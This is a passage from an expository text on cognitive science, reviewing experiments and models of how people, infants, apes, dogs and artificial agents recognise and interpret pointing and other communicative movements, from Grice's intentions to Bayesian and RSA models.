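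The third study tested whether viewers find complicated shapes communicative without thinking about goals. It showed the same paths with and without lakes along both sides. The lakes gave the anthropologist a physical reason to walk as she did, and adding them lowered the average rating from 4.64 to 2.99. The shapes had not changed, so the participants must have taken the surroundings into account. Royka, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger first reported this experiment in *Movement as a message* (2018), where they note that only 9 of the 30 participants mentioned the lakes when describing their strategy.

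Participants might also have chosen "communicating" because they could think of nothing else. The researchers tested this by showing the original paths to people who had heard nothing about messages, and asking them to suggest what the anthropologist was doing and rate how hard it was to think of an explanation. If rare paths were baffling, they should have been rated harder to explain. The correlation between rarity and difficulty was only 0.10 in the original sample, but 0.38 in the replication, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.83. That interval excludes zero, which is the paper's criterion for a reliable effect, though a second analysis found no significant effect. Some participants may therefore have chosen communication partly because they had no better explanation.

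### What the model leaves out

A path's length is a crude measure of rarity, so Royka and colleagues also built a model that considers every place *g* where the anthropologist might be heading:

*P*(*W* | *a*) ∝ Σ *P*(*a* | *g*) *P*(*g* | *W*) *P*(*W*)

Here *a* is the path so far, and the sum measures how well physical goals explain it. The worse they explain the path, the more communicative the model rates it. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.77, about the same as the simple formula's. The correlation rose to 0.90 when the researchers left out two classes of path, which they had chosen because the model predicted them worst.

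People rated paths that went out and back as more communicative than the model did, and paths that meandered towards one side of the screen as less communicative. Royka and colleagues suggest that both differences come from how quickly a path shows that the walker has no destination. Doubling back shows this early, while a meandering path looks purposeful for some time.

Another possible explanation is that the model calculates how probable a path would be under physical goals, but not how probable it would be if the anthropologist were signalling. People may expect signallers to repeat themselves, which would make repetition stronger evidence of communication than its lack of physical purpose alone would suggest.

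The experimenters also supplied the prior by telling participants that the anthropologist would be communicating in roughly half of the videos. In the workshop example, raising the prior from 5 to 50 per cent raises the posterior from 72 to 98 per cent. The ratings show which movements people pick out once they are looking for signals, but not how often they would notice a signal in everyday life.

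### Hand movements and a test in the Amazon

The other four studies used films of a woman who stops stirring a bowl, moves her hands and goes back to stirring. Her eyes are out of frame. In some films the movement served an everyday purpose, such as wiping her hands. In others she displaced the same movement to where it could achieve nothing, repeated it three times, or did both. Displacing or repeating a movement made viewers more confident that it was communicative. Ratings of how weird or familiar the movements looked did not follow the same pattern, so viewers were doing more than picking out strange movements or ones that resembled gestures they knew.

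Royka and colleagues showed these films to the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. In one study, 180 Tsimane' participants watched pairs of videos and were asked to choose the one in which the woman was communicating. Residents of San Borja, the nearest market town, and students at Yale did the same task. The table shows how often each group chose the altered movement over the everyday one. The Tsimane' figures cover only the 120 participants who watched the same versions as the other two groups.

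| Group | Displaced movement | Repeated movement |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' | 56% | 63% |
| San Borja | 61% | 76% |
| Yale students | 84% | 91% |

All the differences from chance (50 per cent) were statistically significant, but the Tsimane' preference for displaced movements was slight. Royka and colleagues suggest that familiarity with experiments may explain the differences between groups, but add that the groups may have understood the task differently.

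A less direct question produced clearer results. In the next study, 59 Tsimane' participants judged whether the woman was alone. They said someone else was in the room in 79 per cent of trials with displaced and repeated movements, but in only 32 per cent of trials with everyday ones. The figures for Americans were 95 and 25 per cent. This is better evidence that viewers took the movements as addressed to somebody, since nobody asked them to look for a message. However, a warm-up example had linked pointing to the presence of another person, and the researchers excluded 26 other Tsimane' participants who gave the same answer every time.

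In the last study, participants described in their own words what the woman was doing. For the displaced and repeated movements, 62 per cent of Tsimane' answers and 81 per cent of American answers mentioned a message, counting only answers that mentioned either a message or a physical purpose.

### How signalers make themselves recognisable

If observers reason this way, a signaler can help them by avoiding movements that seem to serve a physical goal. In *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*, Royka and colleagues calculate which movements a signaler should prefer. Their example has four possible movements, only one of which leads straight to a physical goal. An agent with a physical goal always makes that movement, while a naive communicator picks any of the four with probability 1/4. If an observer starts with equal priors and sees the movement towards the goal, he gives communication a probability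 of 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 20 per cent. If he sees any of the others, he is certain that the agent is communicating. A signaler who anticipates this will usually choose one of those three. If there are physical goals in every direction, only movements that go out and come back are unambiguous.

Seventy-eight people then played a game in which they flew a spaceship by moving a robot's arm over buttons in the top half of a screen. Whenever aliens attacked, they had to warn a partner who could see only the arm. There was no real partner, so nobody could learn from a partner's reactions. Players made 69 per cent of their signals entirely in the bottom half of the screen, where there were no buttons. For most of these, they also moved the arm repeatedly back and forth or in small circles.

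Observers can recognise a movement as a signal even when none of it is wasted. In *Guiding Inference*, Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023) had 80 people walk to one of three fruits on a grid. Half of them were also trying to make it obvious to an observer which fruit they wanted. About 94 per cent of all paths were as short as possible, but people trying to reveal their goal tended to choose short paths that ruled out the other fruits sooner. Another 41 people watched some of the paths and judged which ones came from players trying to reveal their goal. Their judgements correlated at 0.65 with how often such players had produced each path.

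These observers knew that some players had been trying to reveal their goals. Otherwise, the players' actions might have given them little evidence of this. If people trying to reveal a goal take a certain efficient path twice as often as others do, an observer who starts with a 5 per cent estimate that someone is trying to reveal their goal should raise it to only 9.5 per cent after seeing them take that path. The players may not have minded, because they needed the observer to recognise only their goal, not their wish to reveal it. Someone walking behind a stranger at night might similarly cross the road early, hoping to reassure the stranger without the attempt being noticed.

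Efficient signals are a problem for any rule that treats communication and physical goals as alternatives. *Understanding others’ distal goals from proximal communicative actions* (Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) describes two people carrying a sofa. The one walking forwards exaggerates an upward movement to tell the one walking backwards about a staircase, while still moving the sofa. Royka and colleagues acknowledge that their 2022 studies treated the two kinds of goal as mutually exclusive. A more general observer would compare a physical goal alone with a physical goal plus a message, as an observer of a possible demonstration must.

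### Miming with and without the object

Pantomime poses the problem in another form, because a mimed action has to resemble a real one. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating through Acting*, give the example of a driver who takes a phone call while music is playing and turns an imaginary knob in the air. Her passenger understands that she wants him to turn the volume down. To do so, he has to recognise the action she is imitating and realise that she isn't actually performing it.

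Gong and colleagues contrast two theories of how people recognise such gestures. On the *parallel theory*, which they associate with Royka and colleagues, a physical purpose and a communicative one are competing explanations of the movement, so the weaker the physical explanation, the stronger the impression of communication. On the *envelope theory*, the communicative intention contains the physical one, so recognising the physical action helps the viewer see the gesture as communication.

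In one study, an actress performed 30 actions, such as drinking from a mug or twisting a puzzle cube. She was filmed making each movement in three settings: with the object in her hand, with it on the table within reach, and with no object in sight. Thirty students each watched every action in one of the settings, rated how communicative the one-second clip was, and wrote down what the actress was doing.

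| Setting | Average rating (1–7) | Viewers who saw some physical action | Viewers who identified the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in hand | 4.23 | 98% | 98% |
| Object on the table | 5.29 | 89% | 85% |
| No object | 3.87 | 58% | 42% |

Ratings rose when the object moved from the actress's hand to the table, but they were lowest when the object was missing. A simple rule, "no physical goal, therefore a signal", correctly predicts the rise but wrongly predicts that ratings will stay high without the object, since drinking is even less plausible as a physical goal when there is no mug in the room. When the object was on the table or missing, viewers also gave higher ratings to the actions they identified more often, as the envelope theory predicts.

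A full comparison of likelihoods can account for both sets of results. A cooperative signaler chooses gestures that her audience can understand, so she is unlikely to mime something nobody could identify. Suppose that, if she wants to communicate, the chance that she makes a certain gesture is 1 in 20 when a mug makes it intelligible and 1 in 500 when there is no mug. If she has a physical goal instead, the chance is 1 in 1,000 either way. Removing the mug then lowers the probability that she is communicating from 72 to about 10 per cent, because she is less likely to choose the gesture as a message.

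This did not matter in the island experiment because participants believed that the anthropologist and the helicopter had agreed on a code. A loop that looked meaningless could therefore be a message, even if participants did not know what it meant. Royka and colleagues expected gestures without an agreed meaning to be different. They note that such a gesture must resemble a physical action to convey its meaning, but must also show that it is not one, for example by stopping just before the hand touches the object.

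The two experiments may also have measured different things. Royka and colleagues asked whether someone was trying to communicate. Gong and colleagues let participants decide what "communicative" meant, so a viewer could reasonably have given a low rating to a clip he didn't understand. Even ordinary actions with the object in hand averaged slightly above the middle of the scale, which suggests that many participants were not rating whether the actress was trying to communicate. Asking viewers of the same clips whether the actress was alone would help distinguish gestures that weren't meant to communicate from gestures that viewers couldn't understand.

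The same kind of reasoning can apply to objects people leave behind. According to *Inferring the social meaning of objects with intuitive physics*, people can use the effort an unfamiliar object imposes on them to work out what someone meant to communicate with it, even without a convention. A traffic cone, for instance, is too easy to get past to be a serious barrier.

### The Tacit Communication Game

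An agent can also communicate something specific by moving in an unexpected way. In the Tacit Communication Game, two players move tokens around a grid and cannot speak. The sender knows both players' destinations, while the receiver knows only the sender's. She moves first, and has to use her path to show him his destination before finishing at her own. If he then goes to the right tile, they share ten points, minus one for each step she took.

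In *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025) had two groups of 29 and 31 pairs play 120 rounds each on a four-by-four board. Senders invented three main kinds of message.

| Message | What the sender does | Share of messages | Receiver's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter-exit | Steps onto the receiver's goal, backs out and moves on | 64% and 55% | 87% and 88% |
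| Wiggly | Goes back and forth between his goal and the next tile | 21% and 27% | 63% and 76% |
| Pass-by | Crosses his goal without turning back | 15% and 18% | 42% and 29% |

The success rates partly reflect differences between the boards. Senders used enter-exit messages mostly when the receiver's goal lay off the sender's direct route, where any detour stands out. They used the other two message types more when the goal lay on that route, which made the receiver's task harder.

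Buidze and colleagues explain the messages with a *surprise model*. The receiver expects a moving token to keep going straight and to head for the sender's destination. For each possible step *a*, the model multiplies a probability based on direction by another based on closeness to that destination, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The surprise of the step, in bits, is

*h*(*a*) = −log₂ *P*(*a*)

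With the values fitted to the first group, and before the destination is taken into account, the probability is 0.61 for going straight on, 0.14 for each sideways turn and 0.10 for reversing. These correspond to 0.7, 2.8 and 3.3 bits of surprise, respectively. The simulated sender favours surprising steps, subject to a penalty for length, until she has marked the receiver's goal. She then takes the shortest route to her own goal.

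The model reproduced the mixture of messages much better than two versions of it with parts removed. Receivers' pupils widened more at steps with higher calculated surprise, and electrical activity over the front of the scalp followed the same pattern. These measurements suggest receivers noticed the unexpected steps, though pupils can also widen at surprises nobody intended.

### Can surprise replace mind-reading?

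In a companion paper, *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025) argue that senders do not need to reason elaborately about the receiver's mind. They paired 40 human receivers with four simulated senders. One sender used the surprise model, and the other three used increasing amounts of theory of mind. The simplest of these three took the shortest route through both goals. The next visited as few tiles as possible, because it assumed the receiver would guess among the tiles on its path. The most sophisticated assumed the receiver would also consider which shorter paths it could have taken but didn't, much as an RSA speaker might with a pragmatic listener.

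Receivers found the right tile 67 per cent of the time with the surprise sender and 78 per cent with the most sophisticated sender. Both results were significantly better than those with the other two senders. Buidze and her co-authors call the two results comparable because they did not differ significantly, but they report only that *p* was above 0.001. The difference could therefore still be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and elsewhere the paper treats a *p* of 0.02 as significant. Their Bayesian analysis slightly favours a difference, with a 39 per cent probability that accuracy was equal. Surprise is clearly useful, but these data do not show that it works as well as the more elaborate reasoning.

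The claim that the surprise sender behaves more like a human is also doubtful. It sent enter-exit messages 33 per cent of the time and wiggly ones 66 per cent, whereas human senders in both groups of the earlier study mostly used enter-exit messages. The most sophisticated sender used them 83 per cent of the time. Buidze and her co-authors report that simulations fitted to individual players came closer to human behaviour.

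A similar game produced evidence for the opposite view. Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues (2012), in *Recipient design in human communication*, analysed how 46 players changed their messages after a receiver made a mistake. They concluded that simple rules of thumb could not explain how specific the changes were, and that the senders must have considered what the receiver knew and believed.

The surprise model also depends on an assumption about the receiver's mind, as Buidze and her co-authors acknowledge. A sender can surprise the receiver only if she knows what he expects. In the model, she uses a fixed set of expectations that most people share, so she doesn't have to work out what this particular receiver thinks.

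### When nobody has announced a message

Receivers in the Tacit Communication Game know from the instructions that the sender's path contains a message. In terms of the workshop example, their prior is already close to 100 per cent, and they only have to work out which tile the sender means. The game therefore tests interpretation more than detection. Buidze, Sommer and colleagues suggest a version in which players would have to discover that they can communicate.

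Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, had already tested something close to this. Each of two players controlled a stick figure in a box of four coloured squares. They could see each other's movements but not each other's colours, and they scored a point if they finished on the same colour. The experimenters did not assign a sender or a receiver, and every movement could be travel or a message. Since the colours changed every round, players needed to communicate to score reliably.

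Only 7 of the first 12 pairs managed it. Most of them began with a default, such as going straight to red whenever possible. Eventually one player had no red square and moved back and forth instead. Before he knew which colour she wanted, her partner could tell she meant something and gave up on red. The pair later settled on a colour by trial and error. So people can sometimes recognise a signal before they understand it, which limits how far the envelope theory can apply beyond pantomime.

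Scott-Phillips and colleagues then changed the rules for another 12 pairs so that a colour that had just scored was unavailable in the next round. Going to the same colour every time no longer worked, and only two pairs learned to communicate. Across both versions, 17 pairs included a player who apparently tried to signal. The partner noticed in all six pairs that already had a default colour, but in only 3 of the 11 that did not. The researchers counted an attempt as noticed only if the pair went on to build a system from it, so they may have missed some partners who noticed but never agreed on a meaning. Even so, the default seems to have helped by showing players what ordinary movement looked like, which made it easier to tell a signal, such as moving back and forth, from aimless wandering.

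### What an artificial agent would need

An artificial agent needs its own model of ordinary action, including how the surroundings affect it. A robot that fails to see a puddle may mistake a person's detour around it for a message, just as participants rated the anthropologist's path higher when there were no lakes to explain it. The agent also needs to know how people act when they signal, which the models of pointing and showing can partly supply.

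The robot's prior should be the probability that someone is addressing *it*, since a wave across a workshop may be a real signal to a person standing behind it. The prior should be higher if someone has just called the robot's name and lower if she is on the phone. The experiments don't provide a realistic figure because they mostly told people to expect signals about half the time. Developers would have to measure how often people address a robot in the place where it will work.

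The agent can update its beliefs without choosing one interpretation, by weighting each by its probability. In the hunting example, the younger man gave prey a probability of 0.84 if his companion was pointing at the branch, and 0.23 without the gesture. If he is only 72 per cent sure that the raised arm was a point and not a stretch, the weighted average is 0.72 × 0.84 + 0.28 × 0.23, or about 0.67.

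When the agent has to act, it also needs a cost for each kind of error. Let *F* be the cost of responding to a signal that nobody sent, and *M* the cost of missing a real one. If *p* is the probability of a signal, responding risks an average loss of (1 − *p*)*F* and ignoring it risks *pM*. The agent should respond when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a robotic forklift sees a raised hand that may mean "stop", ignoring a real signal might be nine times as bad as stopping for nothing. The forklift should then stop whenever the probability of a real signal is above 10 per cent, which would include the hand in front of the dirty glass. For a robot that unlocks a door when someone beckons, unlocking it by mistake might be nine times as bad as ignoring a real signal, so the robot should wait until the probability is above 90 per cent. A probability of 72 per cent would therefore be enough for the forklift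 to stop but not for the other robot to unlock the door.

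## How much mind-reading a point requires

An automated forklift can stop for a raised hand if it recognises that someone wants it to stop. Grice's definition requires more. The person raising her hand must want the receiver to respond, want him to recognise that she wants this, and want that recognition to be part of his reason for responding. Philosophers soon found cases in which these three intentions were not enough, and each repair to the definition added another layer of intention. If pointing requires all these layers, it is hard to explain how a one-year-old can point, or how anyone could build a machine that does.

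### The hunter who knows he has an audience

Peter Strawson published the first well-known problem case in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (1964). In a forest version of it, the older hunter wants the younger one to believe that prey is near, so he snaps a branch and leaves it where the younger man will pass. The younger man is watching from behind a tree and thinks that nobody has seen him, but the older man knows he is there.

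The younger man cannot take the branch as a sign of an animal, because he saw who broke it. But he can see what the older man wants him to believe, and he trusts him not to want this unless it is true. So he concludes that prey is near. The older man planned on this reasoning, so he has all three of Grice's intentions. Yet he has not told the younger man anything, because the younger man thinks he has caught a friend planting evidence.

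The older hunter is hiding that he knows he has an audience. Strawson therefore added a fourth intention. The signaler must also want the receiver to recognise that she wants her first intention recognised. The older hunter does not want this, because his plan depends on the younger man thinking that the branch was supposed to fool him.

A small change to the story produces a counterexample to the fourth condition. The younger man sees from a reflection in a pool that the older man has spotted him. The older man notices this, but the younger man doesn't realise that he has. The older man can then intend everything on Strawson's list and still be hiding something. A fifth condition would exclude this version, but adding another unnoticed glance would produce a counterexample to that condition as well.

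In *Meaning* (1972), Stephen Schiffer replaced the growing list with a requirement of mutual knowledge. Two people mutually know something if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Lewis had defined a similar notion, common knowledge, in *Convention*. Schiffer argued that people don't have to think through the whole infinite series, which nobody could do. If two people sit facing each other with a candle on the table between them, each can work out any step in the series if it matters.

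Grice preferred to ban the trick itself. In 1969 he suggested that a speaker must not intend her audience to be mistaken about how she expects them to reason. This rules out the older hunter in every version of the story. It also demands much less of an honest signaler, who has no such intention and so meets the condition without thinking about it.

The younger man reaches the same conclusion about prey in every version, so a receiver who only wants to know about the world loses little by ignoring the upper layers. They matter more for responsibility, because if there turns out to be no prey, the older man can deny having said there was. People use this deniability to be polite. Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski (2007), in *A New Look at Infant Pointing*, describe a guest who wants more wine but thinks it rude to ask. He puts his empty glass where the host will see it, hoping the host will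 fill it without realising the guest planned this.

### Attending together

Developmental psychologists reach the same problem by studying joint attention, in which two people attend to something together and not merely at the same time. Children begin to do this at about 9 to 12 months. According to Tomasello and his co-authors, the receiver of a point has to grasp that the pointer wants him to attend to something and wants both of them to know this together. He also has to assume that her reason for pointing relates to their common ground, which is what they know or have experienced together.

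Tomasello and colleagues give an example of why private knowledge is not enough. You have been thinking about buying special tyres for your bicycle but have told nobody. A friend points at a bicycle that has those tyres. You will not conclude he means the tyres, because he can't know that you want them. For you to read the point that way, he would have to know that you want them, and you would have to know that he knew. By "know together", Tomasello and colleagues mean only that both people know that they both know, which is far short of Schiffer's endless series.

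Harder (2022), in *Joint Attention and Communication*, doubts that adding layers of awareness produces openness. He imagines that you and a dog's owner are both looking at her dog in a park. You glance at her furtively, hoping to stroke the dog without asking. She notices and secretly watches you back. As your glances get sneakier, each of you may become aware of the other's awareness to any depth without the two of you attending to the dog together. You would have been attending to it together if you had smiled at her and she had smiled back.

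A defender of mutual knowledge could reply that furtive glances always leave some further layer hidden, which is what makes them furtive. But two people can also refuse to acknowledge something they both know is no secret. Harder's example is persuasive if the dog watchers are in that position.

He also argues that infants cannot be comparing their own view with someone else's. In a 2013 study by Moll and colleagues, children looked at a blue object while an adult looked at it through a yellow filter, which made it appear green. Four- and five-year-olds could say that it looked blue to them and green to the adult, but three-year-olds said that it looked blue to both. Since children attend jointly years before they pass this test, Harder concludes that early joint attention rests on a simpler kind of communication, driven by a need for social contact. But children have to answer an explicit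 question about two views at once to pass the test, so failing it does not show that they have no sense of what another person can see.

### Food under one of two cups

Researchers often use the object-choice task to find out what animals and infants understand about pointing. An experimenter hides a reward in one of several containers and then gives a cue, usually by pointing at the right one. The subject can choose only one container. If there are two, guessing succeeds half the time.

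Apes readily look where a person points and will fetch food they see there. But when the person points at an opaque bucket, they often seem not to infer that the food is inside. Hare and Tomasello (2004), in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, found that this depends on what the person appears to be doing. Chimpanzees chose no better than chance when a helpful human pointed at the bucket, but the same chimpanzees knew where the food was when a competitor stretched an arm towards the bucket and could not reach it.

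The chimpanzees could use the reach purely as evidence. A reach is an instrumental action, and anyone who recognises its goal can infer that something good is in the bucket. This inference takes some theory of mind, but it doesn't require thinking that the person is trying to communicate.

Chimpanzees' failure to use the helpful point is harder to interpret, because the point is also good evidence of where the food is. A chimpanzee that kept track of past trials would soon learn that there is food wherever the human points. Failing the task therefore doesn't show that chimpanzees can read evidence but not signals, since they missed the evidence in the point too.

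In *Apes' and children's understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, Herrmann and Tomasello (2006) made both gestures communicative. They tested ten chimpanzees and two bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. One experimenter, who had been letting the ape have food, pointed at the baited container and said "Look here". Another, who had been taking food away, held out her palm towards the baited container and said "No, don't take this one". The apes found the food in 56 per cent of trials after the helpful point, which was not reliably better than chance, and in 69 per cent after the prohibition.

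An ape can treat a prohibition as evidence too. The experimenter means to tell the ape to keep away. She does not mean to tell it where the food is, but it can infer the location from her wish to guard the container. To do so, the ape must recognise that she wants something from it, which it did not need to do to interpret the reach.

The average of 56 per cent seems to describe almost none of the apes. Of the ten that completed all ten trials with the helpful point, two chose correctly nine times and the other eight exactly five times. An ape choosing at random would get exactly five right only about a quarter of the time, but one that always chose the same side would do so every time, because the experimenters put the food on the left and right equally often. Most of the apes were therefore probably ignoring the point, while two followed it almost perfectly.

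Human 18-month-olds tested with the same two gestures did better with the prohibition, as the apes did. Only the 24-month-olds did better with the helpful point. Other studies have found that 14-month-olds can use a helpful point in a hiding game, so failing one version of this task does not show that a child or an ape cannot understand pointing.

### Sanctuary apes and the distance of the hand

MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, found a different pattern in 20 chimpanzees and 20 bonobos at African sanctuaries. In one experiment, the food was hidden, and the experimenter held his hand about five centimetres from the correct container until the ape chose. In the other experiments, two pieces of food were visible, but the ape could have only one of them. A helpful experimenter pointed at that piece, and a competitive one pointed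 at the other.

| Gesture | Helpful | Forbidding |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig: arm extended, 80–100 cm from hidden food | 56% | 69% |
| Sanctuaries: hand 5 cm from a container of hidden food | 73% | – |
| Sanctuaries: hand 5 cm from visible food | 69% | 42% |
| Sanctuaries: finger about 25 cm from visible food | 57% | 46% |
| Sanctuaries: finger in front of the chest, visible food | 49% | 47% |

The percentages are rates of correct choices. In the Leipzig study, the forbidding gesture showed the apes where the food was, but in the sanctuaries it showed them which piece to avoid. The sanctuary apes tended to go for the forbidden piece when the hand was close to it, even though they lost the food by doing so.

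MacLean and Hare attribute much of this to local enhancement, in which a hand near an object draws attention to it. An ape drawn towards hands would do well with a close, helpful gesture and badly with a close, forbidding one, as these apes did. It would not need to recognise an intention, or even to treat the point as evidence about the food. But local enhancement does not explain the Leipzig results, because the two gestures there were made from the same distance.

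Attention did not always lead to the right choice either. When the sanctuary apes were searching for hidden food, they looked first at the correct container in 89 per cent of the trials where they looked at either container. When they looked there first, they chose it only 78 per cent of the time.

The apes and infants in these comparisons also differ in more than species. An infant has usually spent a year among people who show it things, and it meets a member of its own species face to face. The Leipzig apes sat behind Plexiglas, and seven of the twelve had been raised by their mothers rather than by people. Critics such as the psychologist David Leavens argue that these differences could explain much of the gap. MacLean and Hare note that some apes with extensive human contact have matched infants in basic tests of pointing. Upbringing therefore matters, but these results do not show whether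 such apes have learned what pointing is for or only that it predicts food. In the sanctuary study, 32 of the 40 apes had taken part in similar tests before, so they may already have learned the cue.

### Infants who read the same point in different ways

In a 2005 study by Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello, an adult hid a toy in one of two buckets and then pointed at the right one. Infants as young as 14 months found the toy. In a control condition, the adult aimed the same hand shape at the bucket while absorbed in examining her wrist, and the infants failed to find the toy. Similarly, infants found the toy when the adult gazed at the bucket communicatively, but not when she gazed at it absent-mindedly.

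The control shows that a finger aimed at the bucket was not enough. It does not rule out a learned cue, since infants may have discovered that a finger with a friendly look leads to interesting things. In *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures*, Liebal, Behne and colleagues (2009) also raise the possibility that an infant who already wants the toy may search wherever an adult draws its attention, without considering what the adult has in mind.

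They therefore tested whether infants interpret the same point differently depending on who makes it. Each infant first did a puzzle with one adult, but the last piece was missing. The infant then tidied toys into a basket with another adult. With both adults in the room, one pointed at an orange triangle that could have been the missing piece or another toy to tidy away. Among 24 infants aged 18 months, most put the triangle in the puzzle if their puzzle partner pointed, and most put it in the basket if their tidying partner did. Another 24 infants, aged 14 months, showed no such difference.

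Liebal and colleagues then tried a simpler test, in which 30 infants of each age tidied up with one adult. Either she or a second adult, who had not joined in, then pointed at one more toy. At both ages, infants were more likely to tidy the toy away if their partner had pointed, and no infant tidied it away only when the second adult pointed. The reported statistics imply that only about six of the 30 infants in each age group responded differently depending on who pointed.

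A fixed association between pointing and rewards does not easily explain these results, because the same gesture at the same object led to different actions. But an infant could still succeed by associating the partner with the puzzle and putting the triangle there, without considering what she knows. Researchers could test this by having her draw attention to the triangle by accident, perhaps by knocking it with her foot. An infant relying on the association should still take the triangle to the puzzle, while one who is reading her intention should have less reason to.

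Related experiments suggest that infants keep track of what they have done with someone, not just of what that person has seen. Twelve-month-olds played with two objects with an adult, and with a third while she was away. When she came back, looked towards all three and asked excitedly for "that", they gave her the one she had not seen. Fourteen-month-olds did not do this when they had only watched her examine the first two objects by herself.

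### The dogs

Dogs are generally better than apes at finding food by following a point. Some researchers think dogs understand that the gesture is for them, while others think they have learned to associate human hands with food. *ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Stevens and colleagues, 2023) tested these explanations with 455 dogs at 20 research sites. An experimenter put food under one of two cups and pointed at it. In the ostensive condition, she first made eye contact and spoke to the dog. In the other, she looked down and cleared her throat.

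The team predicted that dogs who understood pointing as communication would follow it only in the ostensive condition. The dogs performed above chance in both conditions, with no significant difference between the two. *Is psychology going to the dogs?*, a presentation of the results, reports averages only slightly above 50 per cent. A pilot study, *ManyDogs 1* (2021), had found that dogs followed only the ostensive point, as predicted, but this pattern did not appear in the larger sample.

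A dog could do this well with only a weak association between hands and food. The similar results in the two conditions favour that explanation, but they don't exclude the alternative, because a person who points while looking at the floor is still pointing, and a dog might recognise the point as meant for it. The infants' control was clearer because the adult was visibly busy with her wrist. Espinosa and colleagues also consider that dogs may take a point as an order to go somewhere, which they might obey with or without eye contact. The dogs also hardly followed either kind of point, so there was little room for eye contact to make a difference.

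### What the pointer has to represent

The same questions arise about infants who point for others. On the account that assumes the least mind-reading, associated with the psychologist Chris Moore, a one-year-old points to get a pleasant reaction from an adult and does not care whether she looks at the object. Liszkowski and colleagues tested this in 2004 by varying how an adult responded to 12-month-olds' pointing. When she smiled at the infant but ignored the object, or looked at the object but not at the infant, infants repeated the gesture more within a trial but pointed less often over several trials. They seemed satisfied only when she looked at both and shared their interest.

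Infants of this age also point at things an adult has lost, without whining for them or showing excitement. Tomasello and his co-authors cite this as evidence for a rich reading, on which infants point to change what others know and feel. But they say it is unclear whether one-year-olds grasp the part of the adult formula in which a pointer "wants us to know this together". They propose that infants have a primitive version of a communicative intention, an understanding that an act is *for* someone. Hidden authorship, like the guest's with his wine glass, appears only at about age three or four.

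The philosopher Richard Moore argues in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development* (2017) that this primitive version is already Gricean. On the standard reading, a signaler must think something like "I intend you to recognise that I intend you to believe this", which requires several nested thoughts and a concept of belief. Moore splits this into two simpler intentions. The signaler intends to get some response, which may just be an action, and she intends the receiver to notice that her gesture is addressed to him. She can achieve the second by catching his eye or calling his name, so she doesn't need a nested thought about what he thinks she intends. If Moore is right, young children can use communication to develop the more complex abilities that others treat as its prerequisites.

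Dorit Bar-On rejects the assumption that communication beyond natural signs has to be Gricean. In *Origins of Meaning* (2013), she points to expressive behaviour, such as an animal's alarm call or a dog's bared teeth. The snarling dog openly shows its anger and what it is angry at, and others respond appropriately without working out what it intends them to think. Bar-On thinks such behaviour could be the origin of meaningful communication. It differs from spots that mean measles because the animal is showing its state to others.

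Much early pointing fits her description, including an infant's excited point at a passing dog. Pointing out a lost object to an adult fits it less well, because the infant seems to be responding to what the adult needs, not showing a feeling of its own. Richard Moore's account covers these cases more easily but has trouble with a finding about older children. In a 1997 study by Shwe and Markman, 30-month-olds asked for an object, and the adult misunderstood but happened to give them the right one. The children still corrected her. A child who only wanted a response would have been content, so by this age children apparently also want the other person to understand them.

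### Stopping after one or two levels

Programmers cannot give an agent endlessly nested beliefs either. They usually stop after a fixed number of levels, starting from a literal receiver at level 0. In an interactive POMDP, the state an agent is uncertain about includes its model of the other agent, and the nesting can be stopped in the same way. Jiang's guide and hunter managed with a single round of reasoning about each other.

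The returns from further rounds of reasoning often diminish quickly. In the earlier example of the word "blue", one round raised the listener's probability for the blue square from 50 to 60 per cent. A second round, in which the listener reasons about a speaker who expects a pragmatic listener, raises it to 64 per cent. A third raises it to 65, and further rounds bring it closer to a limit of 67.

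The RSA levels help the listener decide what the speaker means, while the layers in Strawson's case concern whether the two people can openly acknowledge that she means it. Adding more RSA levels would not let a receiver notice that the older hunter was hiding something, because every level assumes an honest speaker who communicates openly.

### One imagined mind

The "Imagined We" model avoids much of the recursion by having agents reason about a single shared mind. In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, Stacy, Li and colleagues start from an ideal in which one mind knows everything and directs two agents. No such mind exists, but each agent can imagine one and work out what *we* believe, want and intend, using only information that both agents share. The signaler sends a signal to bring this imagined mind into line with something only she knows.

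Suppose the private information is the goal *g*, such as which object to fetch. The signaler evaluates a possible signal *u* in four steps.

1. She works out how *u* would change the joint mind's goal: *P*(*g*′ | *u*) ∝ *P*(*u* | *g*′) × *P*(*g*′). At the simplest level, the likelihood depends only on whether *u* would be true if the goal were *g*′.
2. She predicts what the two agents would do, by planning for each possible goal and weighting the plans by its probability: *P*(*a* | *u*) = Σ *P*(*g*′ | *u*) × *P*(*a* | *g*′).
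3. She evaluates those actions by the real goal, which only she knows: *EU*(*u*, *g*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *u*) × *U*(*a*, *g*).
4. She chooses among signals by the softmax rule: *P*(*u* | *g*) ∝ exp(β × *EU*(*u*, *g*)).

The third step resembles the reasoning of the paternalistic guide in the Wumpus world, except that the plan covers both agents and divides the jobs between them to minimize their combined effort.

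A made-up example shows why this helps. The pair gains 8 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for every step either of them takes. A red circle is two steps from the signaler and seven from the receiver, and a red square is seven steps from her and three from him. She says "red", which fits both. Under a sensible joint plan, she would fetch the circle herself, for 6 points instead of 1, but he would fetch the square, for 5 points instead of 1. He can therefore conclude that she wants the square.

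Toddlers seem to reason in a similar way. In a 2010 study by Grosse, Moll and Tomasello, an adult asked 21-month-olds for one of two identical objects, one near her and one further away. When her hands were free, she could have picked up the near object herself, and the toddlers fetched the far one more often than when her hands were full.

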